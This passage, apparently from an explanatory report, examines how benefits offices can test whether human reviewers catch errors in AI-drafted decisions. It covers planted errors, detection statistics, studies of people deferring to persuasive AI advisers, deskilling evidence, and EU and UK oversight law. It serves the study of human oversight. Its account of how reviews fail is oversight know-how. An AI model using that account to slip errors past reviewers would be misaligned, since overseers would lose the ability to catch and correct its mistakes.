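The table compares the officer with four other reviewers of the same 1,000 drafts:

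| Reviewer | Wrong drafts questioned | Right drafts questioned | Agreement with the AI | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% | Undefined |
| Questions 150 at random | 15 | 135 | 85% | 78% | 0 |
| The officer | 60 | 90 | 85% | 87% | 1.5 |
| Equally able, slower to object | 30 | 18 | 95% | 91% | 1.5 |
| Equally able, quicker to object | 80 | 220 | 70% | 76% | 1.5 |

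The officer agrees with the AI exactly as often as the person who picks drafts at random, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them. Override rates have the same weakness because they measure how often officers replaced the AI's answer, not whether the officers were right to do so. A manager who ranked these reviewers by accuracy would reward the one who is reluctant to object and misses 70 of the 100 errors.

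The office should plant the kinds of error that its random audits find, and report the test results for each kind. If most of the planted errors are wrong sums, officers will score well and may still miss that a household member has moved out. The office also has to confirm that the other drafts are right, or an officer who catches a real error will appear to have raised a false alarm. It must withdraw every draft with a planted error before anyone acts on it.

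A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors an officer catches. If the officer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 31 and 83 percent. Catching 60 of 100 narrows that range to between 50 and 69 percent. At 12 minutes a draft, reviewing 100 planted drafts takes 20 hours, which an office could spread over a year by adding two a week.

### What feedback teaches

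Planted errors also let an office tell its officers promptly what they missed. Officers seldom find out otherwise, because a household that was wrongly refused may never appeal, and one that receives too much has little reason to complain.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how feedback affects reliance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the first four questions, some participants had an adviser that was always right and others one that was always wrong. The first two experiments also included an adviser that was right half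 the time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the adviser persuaded 95 percent of them if its first four answers had been right, 80 percent if its record was mixed, and 61 percent if all four had been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser persuaded 90, 88 and 89 percent respectively, so four wrong answers in a row made no difference.

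The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser. The fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly decided which of the 420 students received feedback, and whether they had a conversation or just saw a line stating the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many gave up their own correct answer:

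| Advice and record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 48 percent of people in conversation, while the adviser that had always been right persuaded 38 percent. The difference was not significant.

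With feedback, people followed the reliable adviser far more often than the unreliable one. This is sensible in general, but here two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer because the adviser had been right four times before. They learned from the feedback how reliable the adviser was, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. If an office's system is usually right and its feedback consists mostly of confirmations, officers may learn to sign more readily. Feedback on a planted error could instead point to the document that exposed it, although Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of feedback.

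The participants in the first three experiments were students at one US university. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and gave all of them feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of these adults after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one. The effect of a good record therefore isn't limited to students, but only the student experiments support the finding that people don't adjust without feedback.

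The setting was also artificial. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and weren't allowed to look anything up, and the adviser was trying to persuade them. A benefits officer can check the file. The officer also reads a draft that includes reasons but allows no back-and-forth, which is probably more persuasive than a hint and less persuasive than a conversation.

An office can't replace the test with a questionnaire about trust. Participants in the first experiment rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most followed its advice on the last question. People who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting wrong advice.

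### Rare errors and heavy workloads

An officer who reviews well when one draft in ten is wrong may do worse when only one in a hundred is. Suppose the officer still questions 60 percent of wrong drafts and 10 percent of right ones. Among 1,000 drafts with 10 errors, the officer questions 105 drafts, 99 of which are right. After some weeks, the officer might reasonably wait for stronger grounds before objecting. An officer who becomes like the slower reviewer in the earlier table would catch three errors instead of six, despite being just as able to tell right drafts from wrong ones.

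When errors are rare, officers' attention may also drift, making them less able to spot errors, as the research on human inspectors cited in *Flow-by-Flow* suggests. Planted errors can help the office choose the right remedy. If officers question fewer drafts, both with and without errors, but d′ stays the same, they have become more reluctant to object. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how overseers interpret what they see, so if a manager complains about every false alarm, officers will probably catch fewer real errors too. If d′ falls, the officers may need shorter sessions, practice or better access to the evidence.

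The test should use few planted errors if real ones are rare. Otherwise it measures how officers perform when they expect mistakes. Adding even 10 wrong drafts to 1,000 that already contain 10 doubles the number of errors officers encounter.

A good record can make a rare error more persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 24 participants had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 96 percent of them, although they had been unsure about that question beforehand.

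Heavier workloads leave less time to find an error. Suppose an officer has seven hours a day for reviewing, and errors take five minutes to find on average. With 30 drafts a day, the officer has 14 minutes for each and, by Lijo's formula, misses about 6 percent of the errors. With 60 drafts, the officer has 7 minutes for each and misses about 25 percent, roughly four times the share. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of officers under time pressure. An office could test the prediction by planting similar errors on busy and quiet days.

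The effect of workload probably also depends on how hard the drafts are to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If an office can't give its officers more time, it can at least put the payslip and the bank statement beside the draft.

### Whether skills fade

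An officer who always starts from a draft gets less practice at deciding cases. The main evidence on how this affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

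The software may not have caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

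| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent. That is almost as large as the fall in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. Three of the six doctors got better and three got worse.

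Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of skill may therefore be real but temporary. That would not help a benefits office much, because its officers use the system every day.

Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with it performed better later, though the study included only six. All three studies measured how well doctors found growths, not how well they noticed the software's mistakes.

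An office can track its officers' unaided skill by giving them some cases without an AI draft and auditing the results. If deciding a case alone takes 40 minutes and reviewing a draft takes 15, doing this for one case in 20 adds an average of 1.25 minutes per case. These cases also give officers some of the practice they would otherwise lose.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The office could also ask officers to record their own view of a case before they open the draft. This keeps them in practice and lets the office count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading the AI's draft. It is less certain that officers would catch more errors.

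Jones and colleagues' participants all answered the questions before they received advice, and many still gave up correct answers. However, in all four experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. A first judgement may therefore protect an officer who has good grounds for it, such as having read the bank statement, more than one who has only guessed. The experiments can't show how much answering first helps, because they had no group that saw the advice first.

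In Dong and colleagues' study, experts also judged first and seldom moved their judgements towards a planted error, but that study had no group that saw the AI's score first either. By contrast, in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received suggestions while they were still gathering information, and the researchers found signs of over-reliance.

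Deciding every case twice would use up much of the time the AI saves. The officer could instead write down only the decisive facts before opening the draft, which is quicker. For the housing case, the officer would have written "three people, but the form is a year old" and "$1,850 or $2,150" before seeing the word "eligible".

An office could test this by randomly selecting cases in which officers write down the facts before seeing the draft, and planting the same kinds of error in the drafts for these cases and the rest. It would need about 150 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 60 to 75 percent in the share of errors caught.

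### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the supplier to provide the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

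According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, Article 26 makes organisations that use these systems responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

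In the United Kingdom, special data-protection rules cover significant decisions about a person that involve no "meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
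- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

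This affects any UK office that plans to leave its safest drafts unchecked, as Lijo's rule sometimes recommends. The ICO would treat those as automated decisions even if an officer's name appeared on them. UK law allows such decisions with some restrictions, but the office must provide safeguards, including a way for people to contest them.

The guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft for consultation, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects the final version later this year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

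The ICO's earlier advice, as described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a good reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly all the time. Reviewers could show that they assess the output by catching errors planted in it. The ICO also advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Officers have reason to doubt this if their office judges them by how many drafts they sign each day.

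### Whether reviewers can do what the law expects

Critics object that these duties depend on an ability that reviewers may not have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the briefing for a workshop exercise told participants that organisations use only very accurate systems, that this makes errors very hard to detect, and that people can't improve on such systems. These claims were not findings of the exercise, but if they are true, an officer's signature mainly reassures the public and gives the office someone to blame.

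The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias looks especially weak. General warnings have done little to reduce this bias in experiments, and much of the problem may come from workloads and deadlines, which the supplier doesn't control.

The experiments may underestimate reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real work. Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't look anything up, so they had little chance of proving an adviser wrong. These limitations are a good reason to leave open whether reviewers are capable.

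Another reply is that reviewers don't have to be more accurate than the AI to be useful. The officer in the 1,000-draft example was less accurate than the AI, at 87 percent against 90, yet checking the questioned drafts could raise the share of right decisions to 96 percent. This holds only if the officer has the time and evidence to check. An officer who can only sign or override may well make decisions worse.

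The law can also be read as requiring officers to be able to notice errors, instead of assuming they can. On that reading, an office has to find out whether they can. If officers question 10 percent of wrong drafts and 10 percent of right ones, they aren't distinguishing between the two (their d′ is zero), and the office can't honestly count their review as a safeguard. But neither Article 14 nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an office could give officers training, authority and time, and they could still miss most errors.

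The AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors and question 10 percent of right answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 16 percent of errors and question 19 percent of right answers. The review also takes about twice as much work. In practice they would probably miss more than 16 percent, because their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

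Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight policies, proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, his proposal would require an agency to justify and evaluate a system and obtain democratic approval for it. That evaluation could include results from planted errors, so that before relying on its reviewers, an agency would have to show that they catch errors. Someone would still have to deal with individual cases, since no approval process could reveal that a particular household's third member had moved out.
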